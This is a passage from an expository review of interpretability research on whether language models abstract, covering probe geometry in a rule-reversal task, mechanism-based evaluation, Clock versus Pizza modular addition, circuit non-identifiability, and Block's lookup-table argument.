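In the experiments on patterns and word problems, the prompt supplies everything that determines the rule. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies a task in which the rule changes without warning. On each trial, the model receives one of four invented words, such as *baf* or *teq*, and answers "left" or "right". The feedback is $25 or $5 for a right answer and $0 for a wrong one. From time to time, the right answer reverses for all four words at once.

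When the answers reverse, a learner that treats each word separately has to discover the change for each of the four words, but one that has learned that the answers reverse together can infer the change from a single mistake and get the next word right. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if the model did this significantly more often than chance. They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 Llama and Qwen models with public weights, and excluded sessions in which the model had not learned the task. The models showed inference in 16.2 per cent of the remaining sessions. Inference was more common in larger models and in people.

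Zeng and Wang used three measures to test whether the models represented the current rule separately from the words. *Decoding accuracy* is how well a probe distinguishes the two rules. *Cross-condition generalisation* is how well a probe trained on internal states for some words distinguishes the rules for other words. A probe that learned a separate pattern for each word could decode the rule but could fail on words outside its training set. *Parallelism* is high if changing the rule moves the internal state in the same direction for every word.

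| Measure for the current rule | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Cross-condition generalisation | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism | 0.407 | 0.495 |

All three scores were higher in sessions with inference, and the differences were greatest in the later layers. Probes distinguished the words almost perfectly in both types of session, so a clearer representation of the words does not explain the higher scores. Even in sessions without inference, the cross-condition score was well above the chance level of 0.5. The models in those sessions had some general information about the rule but did not reliably apply it to new words.

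Zeng and Wang found further evidence for this correlation by retraining the models. Training on sequences from the task raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1 per cent and increased cross-condition generalisation and parallelism. In a second experiment, they rewarded only parallelism in the internal states and did not train the models to predict the sequences. That share rose to 43.2 per cent.

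The second experiment is more informative because, in the first, practice on the task could have improved the answers and the geometry separately. Constraining the later layers raised accuracy on the first test of inference after a reversal by about 21 percentage points, while constraining the early layers raised it by a statistically insignificant 5 points. This difference counts against the idea that any retraining would have helped.

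But retraining changes many weights, and the constraint used labels for the rule, response and outcome, so it may have given the models useful information about the task in more than one way. An interchange intervention would be a more direct test. The experimenter could take the state that represents one rule, insert it into a session that follows the other rule, and check whether the answers reverse for all four words.

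The study also included commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which generally inferred the reversal more often than the open models. Zeng and Wang could test only the behaviour of the commercial models, so their internal geometry remains unknown.

### Scoring the mechanism alongside the answer

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose making tests of mechanism a regular part of evaluation. The evaluator would first write down rules that any reliable solution must satisfy, such as which information it has to use. The evaluator would then use interventions to test each rule on each example, and report the share of examples that pass alongside the usual accuracy.

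Habibi and colleagues demonstrated this with database queries. A user might ask for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy", while the database has a table named *backup* with a column named *website*. To write the query correctly, a model should consult the *schema*, which describes the database and includes these names. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model with 33 million weights. One received the schema with every training example, and the other never did. The results table gives two measures of each copy's accuracy on the test set.

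| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query right | Table and column names right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The model trained without schemas got 93.5 per cent of the names right with no schema to consult, so it must have learned which names usually go with which requests. This method would fail if a new database used an unexpected name.

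Habibi and colleagues tested the mechanism with 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. An example had to satisfy three rules:

- Changing the word must change the model's preference between two answers by more than 0.4 logits.
- Restoring the original internal state at that word's position, in a single layer, must undo at least 90 per cent of the change.
- The layer that works best across all the examples must also work for this one.

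The model trained with schemas passed on 76 examples and the other model on 59. Habibi and colleagues argue that this 17-point gap reveals a difference that accuracy misses, since the models' accuracy on names differed by only about 5 points. But their accuracy on whole queries differed by 22 points, so accuracy already separated the models at least as well. The gap in mechanism scores also has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

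A larger problem is that a model trained without schemas passed 59 per cent of a test for using one. The first rule may explain part of this, because it counts a change in either direction, so a model passes even if the schema word merely disrupts its output. The drop from 72.1 to 10.4 per cent in the table suggests that schemas did disrupt this model's output. The rule also requires no access to internal states, because it compares outputs for two inputs.

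The second rule is easy to satisfy for a different reason. The two prompts differ in only one word, and in the earliest layers the state at that position contains little except the word itself. Restoring that state nearly restores the original prompt, so it should undo most of the change regardless of what the later layers do. In the model trained with schemas, layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89 per cent of the passes. A stricter test would follow the method of Yang and colleagues and use swaps that should produce a particular new answer only if the model uses the schema correctly.

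These faults weaken the demonstration but don't refute the proposal. Habibi and colleagues accept that the thresholds need calibration on models whose mechanisms researchers already know. They also limit the proposal to tasks with a well-defined intended algorithm, because writing an essay or a business plan has no single correct procedure to check for.

Most of the work in testing mechanisms is deciding which variables a task requires and writing prompts that separate them, and researchers have to repeat much of it for each new task. The tests themselves can require little computing, and Yang and colleagues used only two graphics processors. A benchmark with hundreds of puzzles, each with its own rule, would need hundreds of such analyses. An evaluator could reduce the work by analysing a small sample, or by reserving these tests for cases where a shortcut would be dangerous.

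The lack of access to closed models' weights is harder to solve. Companies could run the tests themselves, but outsiders would then have to rely on their reports or get permission to check them. The successful examples also come from fairly small or old models doing short tasks. Cheng and colleagues note that the usual methods apply to producing a single token, while a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. An outside evaluator of a closed reasoning model can change a name in the schema and check whether the query changes to match, but has to report the mechanism as untested.

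## Checking whether another mechanism would explain the same behaviour

When a swap changes a network's answer in the way an algorithm predicts, the result supports that algorithm but does not rule out other algorithms that nobody tested. Different networks may give the same answers by different methods, so an explanation of one may be false of another. A single network may also fit several explanations, which leaves open how it works.

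Most of the evidence on both problems comes from very small networks that do arithmetic or logic, because researchers can examine every part of them.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo 12 works like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes through these pairs, the network added nearly all the other pairs correctly. Nanda and colleagues then worked out its method from the weights.

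The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. It combines two numbers with standard identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then scores each possible answer c by

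cos(w(a + b − c)),

which equals 1 if c is right and is lower for every other answer.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which is the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, only slightly above the 0.87 for answers 1 and 3. On a second circle with k = 5, where each hour is 150 degrees, the answer 2 again gets 1, but answers 1 and 3 get −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, the answer 2 gets 2, and the next-highest answers, 0 and 4, get 1. The network that added modulo 113 used five circles.

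A formula that adds up these cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

### A second method with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. The method above, which they call the *Clock*, has to multiply values that come from the two numbers. Attention makes this possible because it can weight one position by what is at another. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network with constant attention, which treats all positions alike. It learned to add equally well using a different method, which they call the *Pizza*.

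The Pizza also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7 o'clock. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the same direction but nearer the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1 o'clock, on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on a single line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by working out which line is nearest to the midpoint.

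The method has trouble with 10 + 4. These numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. In general the Pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the two numbers. With one circle, the right answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
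|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

A network can make up for this weakness with several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent.

They used the distance factor to tell the methods apart. Their measure of *distance irrelevance* is near 0 if the score for the right answer depends mostly on the distance between the two numbers, and near 1 if it hardly depends on it. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. In a second test, they made a small change to the internal state for one number, then the same change to the state for the other, and compared the effects on the output. The effects should be the same if a network averages the two states, but if it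 multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. The similarity between the effects was 99.37 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33.36 per cent in the standard one.

Measuring distance irrelevance requires only the scores that the networks give to their answers. The definition of behaviour used here includes probabilities, so the two networks behave differently even though all their answers are the same. An evaluator who sees only the answers would miss the difference.

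Zhong and colleagues also compared both formulas with the scores of the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. If nobody had thought of the Pizza, 75 per cent might have seemed reasonable support for the Clock. There may be more methods to find, because only about a third of the accurate one-layer networks they trained arranged the numbers in clean circles, and they left the others for later study.

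### Are the Clock and the Pizza different algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the 2023 conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They took two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type, and studied the combined inputs of all the first-layer neurons that work with the same circle. In both networks, these inputs formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza does. Two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both designs use the same algorithm, and that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. The gap between 0.17 and 0.85 would then be a difference in degree within one method.

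McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion by describing the networks in less detail. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

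McCracken and colleagues argue that trained networks do this approximately. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers close to the right one on that circle. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so only the right answer is in every group. A network needs few circles because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

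The two 2025 papers have the same two lead researchers, so they are not independent confirmations. They also make different claims, one that the networks do much the same thing even in detail, and the other that any differences in detail disappear in a more general description. Anyone who says that two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore has to say how much detail the description includes. For example, column addition in base ten and column addition in base two are the same algorithm only if the description leaves out the base.

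An unsuitable analysis tool can also make one algorithm look like two. To earlier researchers, networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, rather than the few that addition needs, which suggested a different and less intelligible algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because they had analysed multiplication with a transform designed for addition. The right transform shows only a few frequencies, and the network turns multiplication into addition by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

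Some differences between networks remain even when researchers apply the same test to all of them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, trained to track whether a sequence of binary digits has contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 answered correctly every time. For each network, the researchers found the smallest group of units whose states, when swapped, changed the answer as predicted in more than 90 per cent of cases. The group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks may still share an algorithm, since one network can store across three units a value that another stores in two. But an intervention designed for two units in one network could fail in another.

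### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

The networks above learned only one operation. Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and their methods may be less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of these models, all now old: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and analysed only those that the model answered correctly.

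Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the *circuit*, the part of a network that produces a given behaviour, by replacing the states of one component at a time with its states from a different arithmetic problem. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, and neurons in the middle and later layers then raise the score of the right answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with average values, the circuit still accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough for good results.

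Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues listed such patterns and matched a neuron to a pattern if the problems that activated it overlapped sufficiently with those the pattern covers. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one pattern. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

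A collection of narrow rules can give an exact answer. The neuron for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates for 226 − 68. Suppose a second neuron promotes numbers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. If a third promotes numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 satisfies all three. Anthropic traced a rough estimate and a last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that combine in the same way.

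By the behavioural definition, such a model generalises if it gets new sums right, however many rules it needs. It can't rely on a separate neuron for every sum, because there are about 500,000 additions with results up to 1,000 and only 3,200 important neurons. Each neuron therefore has to handle many sums, which share a relation such as "the result is between 150 and 180".

The contrast between heuristics and an algorithm is also less sharp than Nikankin and colleagues suggest. McCracken and colleagues also describe modular addition as a combination of partial clues, and they call it an algorithm. The two cases differ in how well the clues cover the task. In the modular network, a few circles apply to every number in the same way, whereas some of the rules in the language models apply only to certain ranges or patterns, so some sums may have too few rules to single out the right answer.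 Nikankin and colleagues also tested only numbers that are encoded as a single token, which in Llama3-8B means numbers up to 1,000. A longer number is split into several tokens, and the same neurons may not respond to it. Their evidence therefore supports a claim about generalisation within that range, but gives little indication of how the models handle sums outside it.

### Many explanations of one network

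In these cases the researchers compared two or three candidate methods. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead tried to count every explanation that would pass the usual tests. They ask whether explanations of a network are *identifiable*, meaning that only one explanation fits the evidence and meets the criteria in use.

Their main example is a network that computes *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers with three neurons each. A person could compute exclusive-or in at least two ways:

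- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas give the right result for all four inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. For example, when A is 1 and B is 0, "A and not B" is true and "A and B" is false. If the network uses one of these formulas, its neurons should hold that formula's intermediate values.

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they found every way to read its neurons as logical operations without contradicting the neurons' actual values.

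A neuron can be read in more than one way. Suppose its value is 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, about 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If 1 and 2 both count as "true", the neuron computes "A or B". If only 2 counts as "true", it computes "A and B". Both readings fit, and the choice between them affects how the neurons after it can be read. The 85 circuits had 535.8 consistent readings on average, or 45,543 in all.

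In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from a formula and looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They accepted a match only if interchange interventions gave the predicted result every time. The network was deep enough to implement any of 56 formulas for exclusive-or. In this example they tried only two of these formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

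Méloux and colleagues count an explanation as a formula together with its location, so their total of more than 45,000 explanations can include the same algorithm more than once. The network may contain two copies of a step, in which case both locations are correct. The first search also has a lenient test, because a circuit that can compute exclusive-or alone may not be the one the full network relies on. But the second search used interventions in the full network and still found perfect matches for two different formulas.

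#### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer, trained on various logical operations. The median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 in the search starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search starting from formulas. These figures exclude networks for which a search found nothing, and they are underestimates because the researchers tested only circuits that omitted more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one reading in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match in the second.

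Training one network on several operations at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of operations rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decrease because a network trained on more operations has fewer spare neurons.

These two results suggest different conclusions about language models, which are much larger than the test networks but also perform many more tasks. An exclusive-or network has only four basic inputs, so a reading has few cases to fit. A language model receives widely varied text, so a reading that fits some prompts by accident should fail on others. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks may not be representative, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should show why. They also tested a somewhat larger network that distinguishes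 handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Two later studies looked for the problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Searches on different inputs returned circuits made of different parts, but the circuits were interchangeable, so the study treats them as versions of one mechanism rather than as specialised circuits for each kind of input. Someone who found only one of them could describe its function correctly and still be wrong to call it the only circuit.

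*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested pre-trained models from three families on questions in ordinary language, checking every subset of the small group of neurons that a typical study would report. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so the number of rival explanations may vary between prompts within a single model.

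### Inputs that never occur

Testing a wider range of inputs can rule out false explanations, but the test may still omit some combinations. A puzzle from an online discussion of causal abstraction illustrates this problem. A system has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It copies the first input to an intermediate state, copies that state to the output, and ignores the second input. The tester uses only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

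An incorrect explanation might be that the *second* input determines the intermediate state, which determines the output. This explanation predicts the right output on both permitted inputs. It also passes interventions on the intermediate state, because it correctly predicts that setting that state to 1 makes the output 1. By the formal definition, it is a valid causal abstraction of the system for those inputs. But on the input (1, 0), it predicts 0 and the system returns 1.

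One response is that every explanation should state the inputs for which it holds, in this case those where the two are equal. Some limit is unavoidable, because agreement on a finite set of inputs never guarantees agreement on the next one, as with the addition tables. A network may also have learned a method that works for nearly all the text it receives but fails on a few unusual cases, and an accurate account of the usual cases is still useful.

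Stating the condition keeps the predictions correct, but it doesn't make the explanation true. The second input has no effect on the output, even when the two inputs are equal. The tester could discover this by changing the internal state for one input and leaving the other alone, although the resulting combination would never occur in normal use. The same mistake is easy to make with language models, because features of text often occur together. In simple English sentences the subject is usually also the first noun, so a state that tracks one will seem to track the other. Li and Webb's probes on ABA prompts could not distinguish a word's role from the right answer, and only ABB prompts resolved the ambiguity.

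### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view, on which an explanation need not be unique and is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They cite a dispute about a method that searches for alignments between an algorithm and a network's states. Critics objected that the method's interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the network works. One reply was that the explanations still predict and control the network's behaviour.

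This standard is reasonable for a limited purpose. If the aim is to change a network's answer on known inputs, any of the 159 perfect matches will do. But explanations that have passed the same tests can make different predictions outside them. If one explanation places a step in the first neuron and another places it in the second, they predict different results from removing the first neuron. A pragmatic explanation therefore has to specify which inputs and interventions it covers, and users have no reason to trust it on others.

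Stricter criteria could rule out some competing explanations. The simplest would be to prefer the smallest circuit, but in the experiments this still left more than one explanation, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an explanation. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover the whole network, so that researchers must show that any part they leave out has no effect on the behaviour. This would exclude circuits that produce the behaviour on their own but that the full network does not use.

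This requirement is hard to meet in a large model, where most explanations are partial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction is all or nothing by definition, so it can't rank an explanation that covers most of a behaviour above one that covers little. The paper suggests comparing explanations by the distance between internal states. A graded measure would describe partial explanations more fairly, but several competing explanations could then score nearly the same.

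The third reply is to combine several kinds of evidence. Nanda and colleagues did this for modular addition, using the weights, the neurons, the scores and the effect of removing frequencies. A false explanation is less likely to pass four tests than one, provided the tests can fail independently. But later work disputes their account of how the neurons combine the two numbers, so the four kinds of evidence did not settle every detail. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and note that the field's standards are still evolving.

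Different kinds of evidence may also conflict. In one of the experiments in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with ones from other inputs gave opposite results about the same neurons. A researcher who used only one of these methods would have reported a clear finding without learning that the neurons' role depends on the test.

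Perhaps no set of criteria will leave only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same results, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. The comparison holds only for explanations that predict the same result for every possible intervention, and the rival explanations of the exclusive-or network generally do not.

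### Explanations that may not be rivals

The dispute about whether a model first learns classes or individual words assumes that these are two kinds of knowledge. Houghton and Kapatsinski question this for networks that spread what they learn over many shared weights. To predict what follows *give*, a network has to learn that recipients are likely. This fact about *give* also groups it with *sell* and distinguishes both from *go*. The class may therefore be part of what the network learns about each verb, rather than a separate layer of knowledge. They cite Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network as an early example, because the same connections held both the general pattern and the exceptions.

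It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it has learned a class of verbs or only the individual verbs. Suppose a model gives a recipient a probability of 0.7 after *give* and 0.5 after *sell*. A researcher can describe this as a class average of 0.6, with *give* 0.1 above it and *sell* 0.1 below. That description is correct even if nothing in the network corresponds to the average. In that case, "it has learned the class" and "it has learned the verbs" would be two summaries of the same weights, and there would be no clear answer to which it learned first.

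This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it does not show that class and item knowledge are inseparable in every network. An intervention could test a particular case. Suppose changing one internal state made recipients less likely after all verbs of giving, including rare ones, but preserved the differences between the verbs. The network would then have a part that represents the class. Yang and colleagues came close to finding such a part in Llama3-70B, where they could move a word's role in a pattern largely without moving the word itself.

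## Whether abstraction requires a particular kind of mechanism

Two researchers could agree on every step by which a network produces its answers and still disagree about whether it abstracts. The full addition table can show behavioural abstraction by returning 85 however someone words the sum of 47 and 38, but nothing inside it represents a relation that different sums share. Further tests of the table can't settle whether this counts as abstraction without the qualifier "behavioural", because that depends on what the word "abstraction" requires.

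### Ability-based accounts

On an ability-based account, a system abstracts if it behaves suitably over a wide enough range of cases, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. Much current evaluation takes this approach. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), for instance, defines a capability as a model's stable pattern of performance over groups of test items with similar conditions. A single failed item does not show that a capability is missing, because the question may be ambiguous or a program may have misread the answer. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, give a more demanding definition, on which a model *functionally understands* a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. They do not claim that this is the only correct definition, and they also offer one that requires consciousness.

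The best argument for such accounts is that people already judge one another in this way. Nobody examines a colleague's brain before deciding that she can speak French. The philosopher Michael Dummett extended the point to a Martian who learns a human language and a robot that behaves as a speaker does. He thought people would be as justified in crediting either with implicit knowledge of the language as they are in crediting a human speaker, even if the internal mechanisms were entirely different.

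### The machine that looks up conversations

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no range of behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. The same argument can be made about abstraction.

Block began by making the behavioural definition of intelligence as strong as he could. In the Turing Test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed answers from a person's. But judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, answering a remark about the user's father with a stock question about fathers. Block therefore removed the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, since an intelligent person may be paralysed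 or may pretend to be stupid. Under the resulting definition, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

Block next described a machine that meets this definition:

1. English has a limited number of words, and a person can type only so many of them in an hour. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore finite.
2. A very large team lists every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
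3. An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, so the definition counts it as intelligent. Block thinks anyone who knows how it works will conclude it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list. So two systems could behave alike in every possible test even though only one is intelligent. Whether behaviour is intelligent then depends partly on how a system produces it, a view Block calls *psychologism*.

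A critic might reply that this merely gives the word "intelligent" a new meaning. Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other. People who discover this will stop thinking of Jones as a genius, without needing a new concept of intelligence.

Psychologism excludes one kind of mechanism without requiring the human kind. Block imagines Martians who trade with people and write for human journals, but turn out to process information quite differently. He considers it crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He thinks the conversation machine lacks a certain richness of processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but he admits that he can't say much more about it.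 The argument therefore gives a clear example of an inadequate mechanism without identifying an adequate one.

### Whether it matters that nobody could build the machine

The obvious objection is the size of the list. Block takes an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of conversations is

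(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block mainly responds that he is challenging a definition. If intelligence is by definition the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity should be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. The machine is too big to build, but it is not a contradiction. He adds that the limits on storage come from physics, not psychology. If matter were infinitely divisible, the list might fit inside a head, and human minds could still work as they do now.

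Block also suggests that a smaller version might be feasible. The programmers could store a single reply to each possible remark, use a vocabulary of 850 words, and imitate a person who gets bored and misreads questions. On his own figures, storing single replies does not help much, because the machine would need a reply to each of 10<sup>15</sup> opening remarks and then, for each of those, a reply to each of 10<sup>15</sup> second remarks. That makes 10<sup>30</sup> replies by the second exchange. A smaller vocabulary lowers the numbers, but they still multiply with every exchange, and Block accepts that such savings only postpone the problem.

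His main response succeeds against a definition. But people who infer abstraction from a model's behaviour are usually drawing a conclusion about an existing machine, not offering a definition, so the limits on storage are relevant evidence, as they were for a table of twenty-digit sums.

Goldstein and Stanovsky try to reach this conclusion without estimating sizes. They argue that language allows infinitely many texts and a computer can store only finitely many, so a look-up machine must fail on some, and a chatbot that never fails where people succeed can't be a look-up machine. As it stands, this does not answer Block. Only finitely many texts are short enough to occur in an hour-long test, and a machine that had stored them all would not fail it. A longer test would expose the machine, but people can't pass a test of unlimited length either, and Block points out that nobody could pass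 one that lasted 500 years.

#### Adding a condition on the method

Another reply, which Block credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, redefines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method whose resource needs do not grow exponentially. This excludes the conversation machine, but only by placing a condition on internal processing, so it gives up the claim that behaviour is enough. Block also doubts that the condition is the right one. Human thinking may itself rely on methods whose resource needs would grow exponentially on longer tasks. And a computer that worked out someone's replies by simulating every particle in their body might avoid exponential growth, but Block thinks it would not be doing any thinking of its own. He concedes that he has not fully argued this last point.

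A related difficulty affects any definition that mentions ideal conditions, as Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence does. To say what a system would do under ideal conditions, one must decide which parts to improve and which to leave alone, and this takes some knowledge of how the system works. For example, unlimited paper and time would let the column-addition device add numbers of any length, but the table would still have only the entries written on it.

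#### The machine as a null hypothesis

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus among philosophers that Block's machine, which only looks up stored answers, would not be intelligent. They propose using it as a null hypothesis, a default explanation that stands until evidence refutes it. This explanation has to be taken seriously for neural networks, because they can memorise the answers to millions of examples even when the labels are random and there is no pattern to learn. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models can repeat long passages of their training text but can also combine patterns from it into new outputs.

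Refuting the null hypothesis that a model only looks up stored replies does not show that it uses a general procedure. It could instead work as an exemplar model or use a collection of narrow rules for arithmetic. Under an ability-based account, either counts as abstraction if the behaviour is good enough. Anyone who wants to exclude them has to specify what internal mechanism abstraction requires.

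### Representation-based accounts

Yetman's four conditions for representation are one answer. In short, the system must use the information in a state to produce robust behaviour, and that use must depend on the content. Someone who only soaks up spilled milk with a street map of Toronto is not using it as a map. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink for a traveller, whose behaviour has nothing to do with the ink.

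The main argument for requiring representations is that they explain success across varied conditions. Yetman borrows the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many conditions. An explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would differ for each set of conditions. If the squirrel represents its goal and the layout of its surroundings, one explanation covers them all. Robust success, in Yetman's sense, also includes success in situations that could arise but never do. A claim about representation therefore supports predictions about untested cases, which a list of past successes does not do by itself.

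Knowing the internal states of two systems can help investigators predict where the systems will differ in cases not yet observed, although several explanations of one network may pass the same tests. A defender of ability-based accounts could object that the distinction between the systems doesn't matter if they behave alike in every possible case, but investigators only ever observe some of those cases.

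Yetman's conditions are sufficient for representation but not for abstraction, because they apply to any feature, however particular. Even the addition table arguably meets them for the first number in a sum, because the row it selects carries information about that number and the answer depends on the row. For internal abstraction, the state must also represent something that different cases share, as the carry does. Yetman remains neutral on whether the conditions are necessary for representation, so a system that fails them might still represent something. Yetman also leaves open whether a model's representations amount to concepts or understanding.

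### What a model would do if it "tried"

Some philosophers have proposed a *conditional analysis of model abilities*, which relies mainly on behaviour but excludes accidental success. Suppose someone always sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries correctly. They may have memorised each vase's label in the collection, or be picking out the worn vases, which happen to be the forged ones. Even then, they would count as able to detect forgeries if ability required only reliable success.

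On the conditional analysis, a model is able to do a task if, under some set of conditions such as a particular prompt, its output is reliably correct when it "tries" to do the task. The proposal counts a model as trying when its output is best explained by its being directed at the task, which does not assume that the model has any intentions.

A behavioural test for trying checks whether the output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details of the input change. The table lists the results one would expect from this test for three prompts, each of which gets the answer 57.

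| Prompt | After changing 23 to 24 | After changing "+" to "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | No |
| Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34? | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | No |

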